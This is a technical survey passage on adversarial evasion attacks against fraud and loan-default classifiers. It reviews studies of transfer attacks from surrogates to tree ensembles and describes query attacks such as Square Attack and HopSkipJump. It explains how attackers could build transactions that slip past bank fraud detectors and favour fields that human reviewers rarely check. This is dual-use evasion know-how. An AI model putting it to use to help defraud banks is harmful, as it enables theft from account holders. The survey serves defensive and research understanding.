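The most useful account of transfer comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They measure transfer by the target's loss on an example built on the surrogate. They estimate it with the same linear approximation that FGSM relies on, except that the attacker doesn't know the target's derivatives and follows the surrogate's instead. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, the best step against the surrogate has length ε and points along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss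 then rises by

Δℓ ≈ ε × S × R

Here S is the length of the target's gradient, and R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has R = 1, so R is the fraction of the white-box damage that a transferred attack causes.

The logistic model in the first section has weights of 1.2 on the amount and −0.8 on the time since the card's previous purchase. A surrogate that uses only the amount has R = 1.2/√(1.2² + 0.8²) = 0.83, so an attack built on it loses little of its effect. A surrogate with weights of 1.2 and +0.8, which has the wrong sign on the time, has R = (1.2² − 0.8²)/(1.2² + 0.8²) = 0.38. Under the maximum norm, the wrong sign weakens the attack further, to (1.2 − 0.8)/(1.2 + 0.8) = 20% of the white-box effect, because the attack changes the time by the full limit in the wrong direction, which undoes part of the effect of changing the amount.

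S measures how sensitive the target is, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Developers can lower it with regularisation, which penalises large weights. Demontis and colleagues trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of several models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. For every algorithm they could attack using gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. They warn against comparing S across algorithms, and in their own results the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

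The third factor is the complexity of the surrogate. A very flexible model fits accidents of its training sample, and an attack that follows its gradient may exploit bumps in the loss that the target doesn't share. To measure this, Demontis and colleagues imagine training the surrogate again and again on fresh samples from the same source, and take the variance of its loss ℓ at a given point:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

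A high V means that a slightly different sample would have led the attack to a different point. In the digit experiment, the strongly regularised version of each model was the better surrogate, but examples built on simple surrogates needed larger changes before they evaded any model.

The targets were trained on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. Cutting the surrogates' training data to a fifth, about 1,180 images, made little difference for simple surrogates. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fool most classifiers with almost no knowledge of the model. That conclusion is fair for digits, but they assume that the attacker has data from the same source and knows which features the model uses. A fraudster would seldom have a sample of a bank's labelled transactions, and would have to guess how the bank computes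 summaries such as a card's spending over the past day.

### What changes when the target is a tree ensemble

When the target is a tree ensemble, its gradient is zero inside every box, so S is zero and R, which divides by S, is undefined. Taken literally, the formula wrongly predicts that no transfer attack can hurt a tree ensemble. In the example above, lowering both features by 0.5 cut the trees' score from 0.8 to 0.5. The formula fails because it assumes that the loss is close to linear over the whole change, while the trees' score stays flat and then jumps.

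V keeps its meaning when the target is a tree model, because it describes the surrogate. S and R have to be replaced by whether the change moves the record across thresholds that affect the prediction. To do that, the change must alter features that the trees test, in the right direction and by enough.

Demontis and colleagues included random forests of 30 trees as targets, and the results depended heavily on the task. On the digits, small changes were enough for examples built on most of the other models to fool the forests. The researchers found one split that tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. They explain that training picks thresholds from values present in the data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class gets a threshold right next to black. Their attack also altered almost every pixel, which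 made it likely to cross some threshold on the path through each tree.

Forests did much better on Android malware. Each app was represented by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, and the attack could add up to 30 features but remove none. With so few changes, the attack was unlikely to affect every tree.

Fraud detection is like the malware experiment in that a mutability mask leaves the attacker only a few features to change. But amounts and times are continuous, so a small change can be enough to cross a threshold, as with the digits. We can't tell from these two experiments which similarity matters more for a fraud detector.

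### What a transfer rate counts

Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as

transfer rate = (adversarial examples that fool both surrogate and target) / (adversarial examples that fool the surrogate)

The transfer rate counts only the records that fooled the surrogate, so it can fall even when more frauds get past the target. Suppose both models catch the same 100 frauds. With a small budget, 20 altered frauds fool the surrogate and 10 of those also fool the target, a transfer rate of 50%. With a larger budget, 80 fool the surrogate and 32 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate drops to 40%, although more than three times as many frauds get past the target.

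The measured transfer rate also depends on which records researchers start from. A detector with a recall of 80% misses a fifth of frauds before anyone has altered them. If researchers count those frauds, an attack that has no effect on the target can appear to transfer about 20% of the time. They can avoid this by starting from records that both models classify correctly.

Overlapping training data can also inflate the transfer rate. Two models trained on the same records may both learn chance patterns in that sample as well as real ones, whereas an outsider's surrogate, trained on other records, would share only the real ones. A rate measured on overlapping data is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

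Even a rate free of these problems doesn't show that the surrogate contributed anything, because some targets fail under almost any change. Suppose we move each feature of the payment (8.4, 2) up or down by 0.5 at random. In two of the four equally likely results, the amount is 7.9, and the trees pass the payment whether daily transactions are 1.5 or 2.5. So random changes fool the trees half the time. The surrogate's direction fools them every time, but we should compare that with 50%, not zero. If we move each feature by only 0.3, neither the surrogate's direction nor any random one fools the trees.

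A transfer experiment therefore needs a control that replaces the changes computed on the surrogate with random changes of equal size. The control should use the same records and the same mask, alter the same number of features and average over many random draws. This control is especially important for trees. In the digit forest, a change of 0.028 with a random sign would also have crossed the split at 0.002 half the time, so the surrogate's gradient could at most double the chance of crossing.

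### The digit experiments of 2016

Much of the belief that adversarial examples transfer between all kinds of model comes from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). The study used MNIST images of the digits 0 to 9 and five kinds of model: a deep convolutional network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image.

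In one experiment, five copies of each model were trained on separate sets of 10,000 images. Examples made to fool one logistic regression also fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and between deep networks the rate was at least 49%. Examples transferred less often between two support vector machines, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained one model of each kind on the same 50,000 images, then tested the examples built on each model against all the models. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the model they were built on. It misclassified 87.42% of those built on the logistic regression. The deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%. Combining the five models by majority vote gave limited protection, since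 the vote still misclassified 44.14% of the examples built on the logistic regression.

A decision tree often withstands examples built on another tree but not those built on a logistic regression. The size of the changes probably explains most of this difference. Papernot and colleagues tuned the attacks on the deep network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine so that the total change averaged 11.5%. Their attack on trees searches for a nearby leaf with a different label and changes only the pixels tested on the path to it. This attack has no setting for size, and its changes averaged 1.05%. All the transfer rates for examples built on the decision tree come from these much smaller changes, so the experiment can't show whether trees make poor surrogates.

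The high rates into the decision tree have the opposite problem, because the attacks on the logistic regression and the deep network could move every pixel by a quarter of its range. Without a random control, we don't know how many of the tree's errors came from the surrogate's direction rather than the size of the disturbance. The study is important because it showed that examples can transfer between very different kinds of model. But these rates come from one tree on one image task, and a fraud detector with hundreds of trees and a few editable features could behave very differently.

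Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates to imitate a target. They had the target label 100 images, trained a surrogate on those labels, generated new images by moving the old ones along the surrogate's gradient, and repeated the process. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that such imitation improves transfer because it moves the surrogate's boundary closer to the target's. Deep-network surrogates agreed with most targets on about 77% to 83% of test digits, but with the decision tree on only 48%. The tree was the easiest model to fool even though it was the hardest to copy, which is another sign that a shared boundary explains less of its error than the transfer rates suggest.

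They then tested the method on digit classifiers they had built with Amazon's and Google's commercial training services. After 800 queries, examples from a logistic-regression surrogate fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, so the Amazon figure comes from the most favourable pairing in the study.

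### Query and transfer attacks on tabular data

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent comparison and is closer to the bank's situation because all four target models are tree ensembles: XGBoost, LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, and a random forest. The three tasks, none of which uses financial data, are to identify hateful accounts among 4,971 Twitter users, to predict deaths among 83,978 intensive-care patients, and to predict whether 54,825 video broadcasts had high or low resolution.

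The researchers ran two query attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump. Both start with a large change that already fools the target and then shrink it, using only the labels the target returns. The other five were transfer attacks that followed the gradient of a neural-network surrogate and sent each finished example to the target once. They altered a few features at a time and stopped when the surrogate's label flipped. One chose the features at random, and the other four chose those that a separately trained tree ensemble ranked most important.

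Itzhakev and colleagues attacked only records that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly. These were 182 Twitter users and 1,000 records from each of the other datasets. The table gives success rates, in percent, against the gradient-boosting target. "All records" is the share of attacked records that fooled both models.

| Dataset | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Random features: transfer rate | Random features: all records | Forest-ranked features: transfer rate | Forest-ranked features: all records |
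|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 100 | 100 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Intensive care | 98.6 | 98.0 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| Video broadcasts | 82.6 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 73.7 | 49.8 |

The query attacks did better everywhere, which is unsurprising because they could query the target without limit and started from records it already misclassified. On the first two datasets, they succeeded at least 97.9% of the time against every target. A bank that tested its trees only with transfer attacks would have thought them much safer than they were.

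Whether the examples transferred depended heavily on which features the attacks altered. On the Twitter data, the attacks fooled the same surrogate network in 180 of 182 cases whichever features they altered. Of those 180 examples, 25 also fooled the gradient-boosting model when the features were chosen at random, and 156 did when a random forest ranked them. The likely reason is that a neural network responds a little to nearly every feature, while trees respond only when a feature they test crosses a threshold. An attacker who knows roughly which features matter to trees can therefore use a neural surrogate to make examples that transfer much more often. Ranking the features helped more in some cases than in others. Across the four targets and four rankings, transfer rates ranged from 20.6% to 86.7% on the Twitter data and from 18.4% to 55.3% on the intensive-care data.

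In the video results, the transfer attack was weaker than HopSkipJump, succeeding on 49.8% of all records compared with HopSkipJump's 57.6%. Its transfer rate of 73.7% makes it look stronger because that rate is calculated only over the 67.6% of altered records that fooled the surrogate.

That 49.8% also deserves some suspicion. All five transfer attacks scored between 49.7% and 50.3% against this target, however they chose their features, and half of the attacked records came from each class. A target that gave every altered record the same label would get exactly half of them wrong. The changes may therefore have pushed the broadcasts into an unusual region where the model always gives the same answer, in which case the surrogate's gradient contributed little. Random changes of equal size would have tested this, but none of the seven attacks is such a control. (The attack on random features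 still takes the direction and size of each change from the surrogate.)

The training data may also have overlapped. Itzhakev and colleagues balanced the training set by duplicating records of the rarer class before dividing it between the target and the surrogate. Balancing the classes in the Twitter data takes about eight copies of each hateful user, so many of the same users probably ended up in both models' training data. This could have raised the transfer rates on the Twitter data in particular.

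Few other studies of tabular data measure transfer. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that only 15 tested whether adversarial examples fooled a second model. They report that another 5 mentioned the question without testing it and 32 ignored it, which leaves one study unaccounted for. They suggest that the field is still working on attacks against a single known model, as computer vision did before research on transfer expanded.

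## Do attacks built on one model transfer to other fraud detectors?

Adversarial examples built on one fraud or credit model often fool another, but the published success rates range from 9% to 100%. Few researchers have tested this on financial data. Zeng and colleagues attack each model directly, and Niewzwaag and colleagues use "transfer" to describe whether training a model against one attack protects it from another. Only three of the experiments below build examples on a neural network and try them on trees, which is the test of whether results on feedforward networks carry over to the tree ensembles that banks often use.

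### Rebuilding a bank's features from past transfers

A fraudster who has taken over an online bank account can change most of the model's inputs only indirectly, through the amount and time of a transfer, as with Feedzai's detector. A gradient-based attack that directly edits the inputs that summarize past transfers can return a combination of values that no real transfer would produce.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, avoid this problem by starting from the transfer and calculating the summaries. Their simulated attacker controls the victim's account and has a month of the victim's past transactions (18 on average), plus a set of bank transactions for training a surrogate. The attacker picks an amount and calculates the summaries for a transfer at various times. The surrogate scores each record, and the attacker makes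 only the transfers that the surrogate passes.

The attacker has few transfer times to consider because the summaries change in steps. If the victim's only transfer took place at 9:00 on Monday, a count of transfers in the past 24 hours doesn't change again until 9:00 on Tuesday. The surrogate only has to score records, so it can be a model without a gradient, such as the random forests that Carminati and colleagues use.

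A banking group supplied 548,833 transactions from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15, with the known frauds already removed. With help from bank staff, the researchers designed synthetic frauds and added them at a rate of about 1%. They trained the detectors on the 2014–15 data up to January and attacked accounts in February. Each detector flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores, about as many as a bank's analysts could inspect.

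Four of the six targets were a random forest, XGBoost, a logistic regression and a feedforward network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The fifth combined a random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal records but reproduces unusual ones badly. The sixth was Banksealer, which builds statistical profiles of customers and is in use at the bank.

Carminati and colleagues compare four attackers. The black-box attacker trains the surrogate on the 2012–13 data and guesses which features the bank computes. A better-informed version of this attacker has the bank's own training data. The grey-box attacker knows the feature definitions but has only the older data. The white-box attacker uses an exact copy of the detector.

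The evasion rate is the share of attempted frauds that the detector lets through, averaged over victims. Since the attacker attempts only frauds that the surrogate lets through, this is close to a transfer rate. The table gives the results for an attacker who attempts five bank transfers of 15,000 euros from each of 320 accounts, for a possible total of 24 million euros. Cells with two figures show the evasion rate, then the money stolen in millions of euros. The white-box evasion rate was always 100%.

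| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Black-box | Black-box with bank's data | Grey-box | White-box (money only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 62%, 8.1 | 59%, 6.3 | 65%, 8.3 | 7.7 |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 87%, 13.4 | 83%, 10.5 | 93%, 14.1 | 17.6 |
| Autoencoder and forest | 10.3% | 84%, 11.8 | 78%, 8.7 | 90%, 11.8 | 6.6 |
| Feedforward network | 13.3% | 88%, 14.0 | 87%, 11.6 | 93%, 14.6 | 18.2 |
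| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98%, 16.2 | 98%, 13.8 | 100%, 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75%, 11.7 | 75%, 9.5 | not run | 5.3 |

The random forest was the hardest model to evade here, even though the surrogate was also a random forest. Across this strategy and two others with smaller transfers, black-box evasion rates were 60% to 63% for the forest and 85% to 89% for the feedforward network. The forest's detection rate on ordinary frauds probably matters more than its similarity to the surrogate, since the detectors that missed more of these frauds were generally easier to evade.

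The miss rates on ordinary frauds also provide a rough baseline. Banksealer missed 88.5% of ordinary synthetic frauds, so an evasion rate of 75% doesn't show that the attack achieved anything. The forest missed only 3.8%, so a high evasion rate against it would be much better evidence that the attack worked. The baseline is only rough because the ordinary frauds followed different patterns from the attacker's. A proper control would make bank transfers of the same size at random times, without using the surrogate.

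Partial knowledge made little difference. Evasion rates were mostly a few points lower with the bank's data than with only the older data. On this evidence, a bank gains little by keeping its feature definitions secret. However, both datasets came from the same bank, so even the black-box attacker had an unusually suitable surrogate. Carminati and colleagues did not test a surrogate trained on another bank's customers, and an outsider using one might do worse.

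The white-box attacker stole less than the black-box attacker from three of the six detectors. The researchers had tuned the white-box attack never to trigger an alert, so it gave up some fraudulent transfers that would have gone through. The white-box losses therefore measure how much an attacker could take unnoticed, although the researchers describe them as an upper bound.

Evasion rates per transfer also overstate a fraudster's chances, because one alert can expose the whole attack. When the black-box attack used five large transfers per account, the forest detected it on 68% of accounts and the feedforward network on 22%. With twenty transfers of 2,500 euros, the forest detected it on 93% of accounts and the feedforward network on 44%.

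### A 94% transfer rate from a logistic regression

*Foe for Fraud* reports one of the highest transfer rates into a tree ensemble. The researchers used FGSM with ε = 2.2 to attack a logistic regression trained on CCFD, one of the card datasets in *FraudBench*. They altered the roughly 90 test frauds that this model had caught, which lowered its recall from 0.92 to 0.56 and produced 36 successful examples. Of these, 34 also evaded a random forest trained on the same dataset, a transfer rate of 94%. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%.

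The surrogate was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, so this result gives no direct evidence about feedforward networks. A logistic regression's gradient points in the same direction for every fraud, while a network's can vary between frauds, and some of that variation may reflect quirks that a forest doesn't share.

The change was also very large. In this dataset, the standard deviations of the 28 anonymised features range from about 0.33 to 1.96, so a shift of 2.2 is between 1.1 and 6.7 standard deviations. Baviskar's attacks on a feedforward network used a shift of 0.05. In the one altered transaction that *Foe for Fraud* prints, the shift is larger than the original value for 22 of the 28 features. The amount falls only from 19.73 to 17.53, and the time changes by 2.2 seconds. Nearly all the effect must therefore come from the anonymised features. Each is a mathematical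 combination of the original fields, and a fraudster cannot set them one by one.

The study doesn't test random changes as a control, which is a serious omission. Fraud is so rare in this dataset that the forest labels almost everything legitimate. Moving 28 features by 2.2 in random directions might also take many frauds out of the small region the forest flags.

The logistic regression's reported recall is also puzzling, because it stays at 0.56 however far ε rises above 2.2. The paper suggests that larger changes no longer affect the classification, but that cannot be right for a logistic regression. Each fraud's z keeps falling in proportion to ε, so all the frauds should eventually pass. An unreported limit in the attack's settings may have stopped the remaining frauds from passing, in which case the 36 successes could be an unusual selection.

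The forest's scores are also inconsistent. The paper reports a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95, but its confusion matrix shows 96 frauds caught, none missed and five false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00. Swapping the matrix's axes would fix this, but the test set would then contain 101 frauds, while a stratified fifth of the dataset's 492 frauds is about 98. Either way, the forest is nearly perfect, which may mean that some of these frauds were also in its training data. If it had memorised them, it might miss them after a large change in any direction.

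### From neural networks to trees, and back

Carminati and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in an appendix. They trained a feedforward network and a random forest of 200 trees on the same 2012–13 data with the same features, then used three white-box attacks on the network to create adversarial examples. These attacks edited the summaries directly, which would require an insider who could write to the bank's database.

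| Attack on the network | Fooled the network | Fooled the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient steps | 99.3% | 16.1% |
| Saliency map (changes the most influential features) | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner (seeks the smallest Euclidean change) | 12% | 9.3% |

Carminati and colleagues call this poor performance, especially as the attacks had to change the features a lot. The true effect may be even smaller, since some of the 16.1% could be frauds that the forest would have missed without any changes. The Carlini–Wagner result is particularly doubtful as evidence of transfer, because that attack rarely fooled even the network.

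Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, found a much higher transfer rate on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications. They wanted to tell rejected applicants what would have got them a loan, such as requesting a smaller amount or having a longer employment record, and were not studying fraud. To find these explanations, they followed the gradient of a network with one hidden layer of 15 units, changing a limited number of attributes until the network's decision flipped. They then tested the altered applications on a random forest of 100 trees trained on the same data. On average over 100 repetitions, 86.1% also flipped the forest's decision.

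This figure covers only applicants on whom the two models originally agreed, at most 200 people. It combines rejected and accepted applicants, though turning an acceptance into a rejection is not evasion. Moore and colleagues also limited how many attributes could change but not by how much, and one of their printed examples changes the applicant's recorded sex. The network and the forest clearly had similar decision boundaries, but the rate is weak evidence of what a dishonest applicant could achieve.

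*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative comparison. The team built adversarial examples on nine models of Lending Club loans and tested each set on all nine, so the results cover transfer from networks to trees and from trees to networks. Their attack first runs CAPGD, the gradient method that Zeng and colleagues used, and then a slower genetic search that needs only the model's scores. On trees, the attack can use only the search. Every altered loan had to satisfy nine rules for valid records and stay within a distance of 0.5 from the original.

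The table covers three feedforward networks and the two tree ensembles. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, VIME first trains by filling in hidden features, and STG learns gates that switch features off. Each figure is the target's recall in percent, averaged over five runs of the attack, so a lower number means that more examples got through. (The paper describes the classes as accepted and rejected requests, but the class under attack makes up about a fifth of the data, as defaults do.)

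| Examples built on | RLN | VIME | STG | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 2.8 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| STG | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 53.4 | 63.8 | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| XGBoost | 30.3 | 50.7 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 |

Adversarial examples built on RLN and VIME defeated both tree ensembles almost completely. The RLN examples cut XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 11.8%, so it missed 83% of the defaults it had previously caught. Transfer in the other direction was weaker but still substantial. Examples built on XGBoost cut RLN's recall by 56%, and those built on the random forest cut it by 41%. STG withstood examples from every other model, which shows that feedforward networks can differ greatly from one another.

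The examples built on RLN also hurt the random forest far more than the direct attack on it, which left a recall of 27.5%. The genetic search must have missed many adversarial examples, so the direct attack makes the forest look more robust than it is. The weak search also explains part of the difference between the two directions of transfer, because many examples built on the forest failed to fool the forest itself and so had little chance of fooling other models. STG is a poor surrogate for a similar reason, since the attack on it lowered its recall only to 52.6%.

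Djilani and colleagues compare their results with those on unaltered loans, but not with those on loans changed randomly by the same amount. The conventional models also come from one benchmark and probably share their training data. For both reasons, attacks built on an outsider's surrogate might do less damage than these figures suggest.

The choice of dataset also makes a large difference. On phishing data in the same study, the RLN examples lowered the random forest's recall only from 95.9% to 76.3%, and XGBoost's from 97.4% to 57.0%. Loan default is much harder to predict than phishing. The loan models miss about a third of defaults even without an attack, so many of the defaulters they catch probably score just above the threshold. One change can then move them below it in several models at once. The synthetic bank frauds were easier to recognise, which may be why so few examples transferred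 from Carminati and colleagues' network to their forest.

### Forty-four transactions sent to a production system

In the experiments described so far, researchers attacked models in their own tests. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) also sent adversarial examples to a fraud system in daily use. They first adapted three query attacks to financial records: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and the finite-difference attack ZOO.

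The researchers developed their changes to the attacks on the German loan data, using an XGBoost model that flagged risky applications. The original attacks assume that the model's rejection threshold is 0.5. But risky applications are the minority, and the researchers had set the threshold at 0.192 to catch more of them. The attacks therefore treated an application with a score of 0.275 as accepted although the model still rejected it. None of the three attacks succeeded on any of the 82 applications. Once the researchers corrected the threshold in the attacks, all three succeeded every time.

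For ZOO, they also had to replace the loss function that the attack minimises. The new one is

loss = max(f(x) − τ, −ν)

where f(x) is the model's score and τ its threshold. If ν is 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the score reaches the threshold. A larger ν pushes the score further below it, which makes the example more likely to fool a different model.

At this stage, many of the altered applications were impossible. HopSkipJump produced unrealistic values 87% of the time, the boundary attack 47.6% and ZOO 1.6%. Cartella and colleagues then made the attacks correct these values as they ran, for example by rounding whole numbers and choosing exactly one option for each category. They also froze four features, including age and credit history, that they assumed applicants could not change. The success rate stayed at 100%.

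The last adaptation deals with human reviewers. The researchers multiply each feature's change by a weight before measuring the total distance:

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

Here h is 1 if reviewers usually check the feature and 0 if they don't, while v is the feature's importance to the model, from 0 to 1. When α and β are both 0.5, a feature with v = 1 gets a weight of 1 if reviewers usually check it and 0 if they don't. An unchecked feature with v = 0 gets 0.5, since changing it achieves nothing. The attack therefore favors changing features that matter to the model but that reviewers don't usually check.

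With this distance, the boundary attack changed 214 checked fields across the 82 applications, down from 592, or about 2.6 per application instead of 7.2. The improvement was only about 16% for HopSkipJump and ZOO. No reviewer examined the altered applications, and the researchers assumed which ten of the twenty original features a reviewer would check. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can avoid chosen fields, but not that it can deceive people.

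The attacks with the 100% success rate queried the same model that they fooled, so that figure is not a transfer rate either. For the production test, Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate model to build 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the real system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and accepted 6 (13.6%) without human review. For confidentiality, the paper doesn't disclose the type of surrogate or target, or describe the transactions. It generally assumes that the attacker has the training data.

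Six successes out of 44 give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. The 35 lower scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the original frauds scored near the top of the scale, with little room to rise, almost any change might lower their scores. The method may also be able to do better than 13.6%. The researchers plan to aim for lower surrogate scores in future, which would leave a larger margin for differences between the models.

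### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table lists the main results. For Carminati and colleagues' main experiment, it gives the range of black-box results across all six detectors and all three strategies.

| Study | Surrogate and target | Data | Attacker's knowledge | Limit on changes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues | Random forest to six detectors | Bank transfers, synthetic frauds | Older data from the same bank, victim's past month | Fixed amounts, free choice of time | Up to 1,600 per strategy, ten runs | 54–100% passed |
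| Carminati and colleagues, appendix | Feedforward network to random forest | Bank transfers, synthetic frauds | Target's data and features | Large changes to summaries | Not reported | 9.3–16.1% passed |
| *Foe for Fraud* | Logistic regression to random forest | Real card frauds | Target's dataset and features | 2.2 per feature, unscaled | 36 | 94% passed |
| Moore and colleagues | Feedforward network to random forest | German loans | Target's data and features | Number of attributes, not size | At most 200 applicants, 100 repetitions | 86.1% flipped |
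| Djilani and colleagues | RLN to XGBoost | Lending Club loans | Probably target's data | Distance of 0.5, valid records | Five runs | Recall fell from 67.9% to 11.8% |
| Cartella and colleagues | Undisclosed to production system | Undisclosed | Probably target's training data | Valid values, editable fields | 44 | 13.6% accepted |

These percentages have different denominators, so their average would not describe any particular attacker or bank. The 34 successes in *Foe for Fraud* are 94% of the 36 examples that fooled the logistic regression, but only about 38% of the 90 or so frauds attacked. Djilani and colleagues count every default, including those the target missed before any attack. Carminati and colleagues average over victims and leave out every transfer that the surrogate would have flagged.

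Converting all the results to the same denominator would not make them comparable, because the attackers could make very different changes, from choosing the time of a money transfer to altering 28 abstract features at once. Most attackers also had the target's own training data, and none of the studies tested random changes as a control.

Still, lacking a useful gradient did not protect trees from transfer attacks in any of the studies. Adversarial examples built on a logistic regression, on other forests and on several feedforward networks all fooled tree ensembles at least some of the time. The loan results are strong enough that a lender should expect an attack built on a feedforward network to threaten its tree ensemble, at least if the attacker has similar data.

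There is much less evidence on fraud detectors. The most realistic experiment uses random forests as surrogates, with real customers' transaction histories and changes that a fraudster could make. The experiment that starts from a feedforward network edits summaries that a fraudster cannot change, and even then at most about one in six examples evaded the forest. None of these studies measures how often examples from a feedforward network would fool a bank's tree ensemble if the attacker could change only the details of a payment.

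## Which model family holds up best when attacked directly without gradients?

Query attacks use only a model's outputs, so the same attack can be run on both tree ensembles and neural networks. Gradient-based attacks don't work well on trees, and the exact attacks on trees need thresholds that a network doesn't have. The published comparisons have no consistent winner. In *FraudBench*, XGBoost kept the highest score on three of four financial datasets and came last on the fourth. In a study of card fraud, a random forest resisted one kind of attacker better than a network did, but resisted another kind worse on real card data. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers ran the attacks.

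### Square Attack: random search on scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s. The attack makes a random change within the perturbation budget, submits the result and keeps the change only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour, which for a fraud detector means that the fraud score falls. It repeats this until the payment passes or the queries run out.

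The attack saves queries by always changing every feature by the maximum allowed amount, to either ε above or ε below its original value. Each new attempt switches some features from one side to the other, many at first and fewer later. In an image, the switched pixels form a square, which works well against convolutional networks because their filters also cover small patches. Neighbouring columns in a table of transactions are not related the way neighbouring pixels are, so squares offer no advantage there, but the random search still works.

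With a budget of 0.5, an attack on the three-tree detector might start by moving the 840-dollar payment from (8.4, 2) to (8.9, 2.5), where the score is still 0.8. It switches the daily transactions to 1.5, but the score stays at 0.8, so it discards the change. It then switches the amount to 7.9, the score drops to 0.5, and the payment passes. The flat regions that defeated FGSM wasted only one of this attack's queries.

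Square Attack can still miss adversarial examples because it tries only the two extremes of each feature's allowed range. Suppose a detector flags payments of 790, 815 and 840 dollars but passes one of 800. Starting from 815 with a budget of 25 dollars, the attack would try 790 and 840 but never 800. The published convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers a variant of the attack on smooth functions, and a tree ensemble's score is not smooth.

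### HopSkipJump: boundary search on decisions

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed an attack that needs only the model's decision, such as whether it approved a payment. The attack starts from any record that the model accepts. A binary search between that record and the original fraud finds a point just on the accepted side of the boundary. The attack then submits small random variations of this point and averages their directions:

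g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Here u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is 1 if the model accepts the variation and −1 if it doesn't. The average g points into the accepted region. The attack steps in that direction and then searches back towards the original fraud, which usually brings it to a closer point on the boundary. It then repeats from there.

Suppose the attack on the same payment starts from (6.4, 0), which the trees accept. The binary search ends at about (8.0, 1.6), 0.57 from the original. Random variations around that point pass if they lower the amount and fail if they raise it, regardless of the daily transactions, so g points towards smaller amounts. The attack then steps to (7.43, 1.6) and searches back towards the original, reaching (8.0, 1.83), which is 0.43 away. The closest possible adversarial example is 0.40 away.

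This works on trees because every model's decision jumps at the boundary, including a neural network's. Unlike ZOO, which takes its measurements around the original record, HopSkipJump takes them where the decision changes. (The accuracy guarantee for g assumes a smooth boundary, so it doesn't cover the corners of a tree's boxes.)

Square Attack searches for any adversarial example within a fixed budget, while HopSkipJump has no budget and tries to make the change as small as possible. To calculate HopSkipJump's success rate for a given budget, Chen and colleagues count only the examples that fall within it. Skipping that step can make HopSkipJump look much stronger than it is.

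### FraudBench's comparison of three families

Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on their feedforward network, on XGBoost, and on a mixed ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and a feedforward network. They set ε = 0.1, used a 10% sample of each dataset and averaged the results over three runs.

The benchmark handles the rules for valid records in three ways. An unconstrained attack ignores them. With filtering, the researchers run the same attack and then discard the invalid records. The third approach enforces the rules during the attack, with or without a mutability mask. The researchers ran Square Attack only unconstrained and with filtering. The table gives the PR-AUC.

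| Dataset | Network, unconstrained | XGBoost, unconstrained | Mixed ensemble, unconstrained | Network, filtered | XGBoost, filtered | Mixed ensemble, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

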